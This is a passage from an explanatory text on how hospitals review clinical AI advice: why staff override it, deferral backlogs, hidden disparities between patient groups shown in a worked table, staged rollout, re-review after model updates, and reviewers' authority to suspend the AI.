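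If staff override too much correct advice, the hospital should talk to them before making overriding harder. The panel may have missed something that was obvious at the bedside. The staff may have agreed with the advice but lacked a test, a drug or the time to act on it, in which case a hard stop would only add to their work. If they did not realize how reliable the advice was, coaching with real cases may help, as it seems to have done at Penda. If most of the overridden advice was for patients near the cut-off, the cut-off and the staff's decisions probably reflect different stances, and the hospital should move the cut-off to match its own stance.

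Unresolved deferrals can build up because there are too few reviewers or too many referrals. The scores described earlier show which is the cause. If second opinions often correct a decision, they justify more staff. If they almost always confirm what the clinician would have done, the hospital can narrow the trigger, for example by dropping disagreements that would not change the patient's care. A trigger that rarely changes a decision can still be justified if it helps a few patients with a dangerous illness, so the hospital should base its choice on the points saved rather than the share of decisions changed.

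Differences between patient groups need the most care, because equal rates can hide unequal care. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 suggestions for younger patients and 1,000 for older ones:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 40 | 60 |
| Right suggestions overridden | 50 | 30 |
| Override rate | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 10 | 90 |

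The override rates are identical, but staff accept nine times as many wrong suggestions for older patients. This is because the AI is wrong three times as often for this group, and staff catch only 40% of its errors, compared with 80% for other patients. Fixing the AI would not make staff better at catching its errors. If the AI is less accurate for one group, a higher override rate for that group may be what the hospital wants, and pushing staff to equalize the rates would do harm. Reviewers will need to sample smaller groups more heavily, or they will have too few cases to detect these differences.

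The hospital should change one thing at a time and, where it can, introduce each change on randomly chosen wards or shifts first. Otherwise it could credit the change with an improvement that was already under way, like the one in the antibiotic trial's control practices. The hospital should also do a new round of reviews after each model update, because its accuracy table is evidence only about the version it reviewed. Agweyu and colleagues likewise describe their results as a benchmark for one model at one time.

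The people who run these reviews need authority to suspend the AI without waiting for the next committee meeting. Changes to the stance itself should go through whoever originally weighed the harms of each kind of error. Reviewers should take them the figures if missed cases turn out to do less harm than the hospital assumed, or if needless escalations are crowding out sicker patients.
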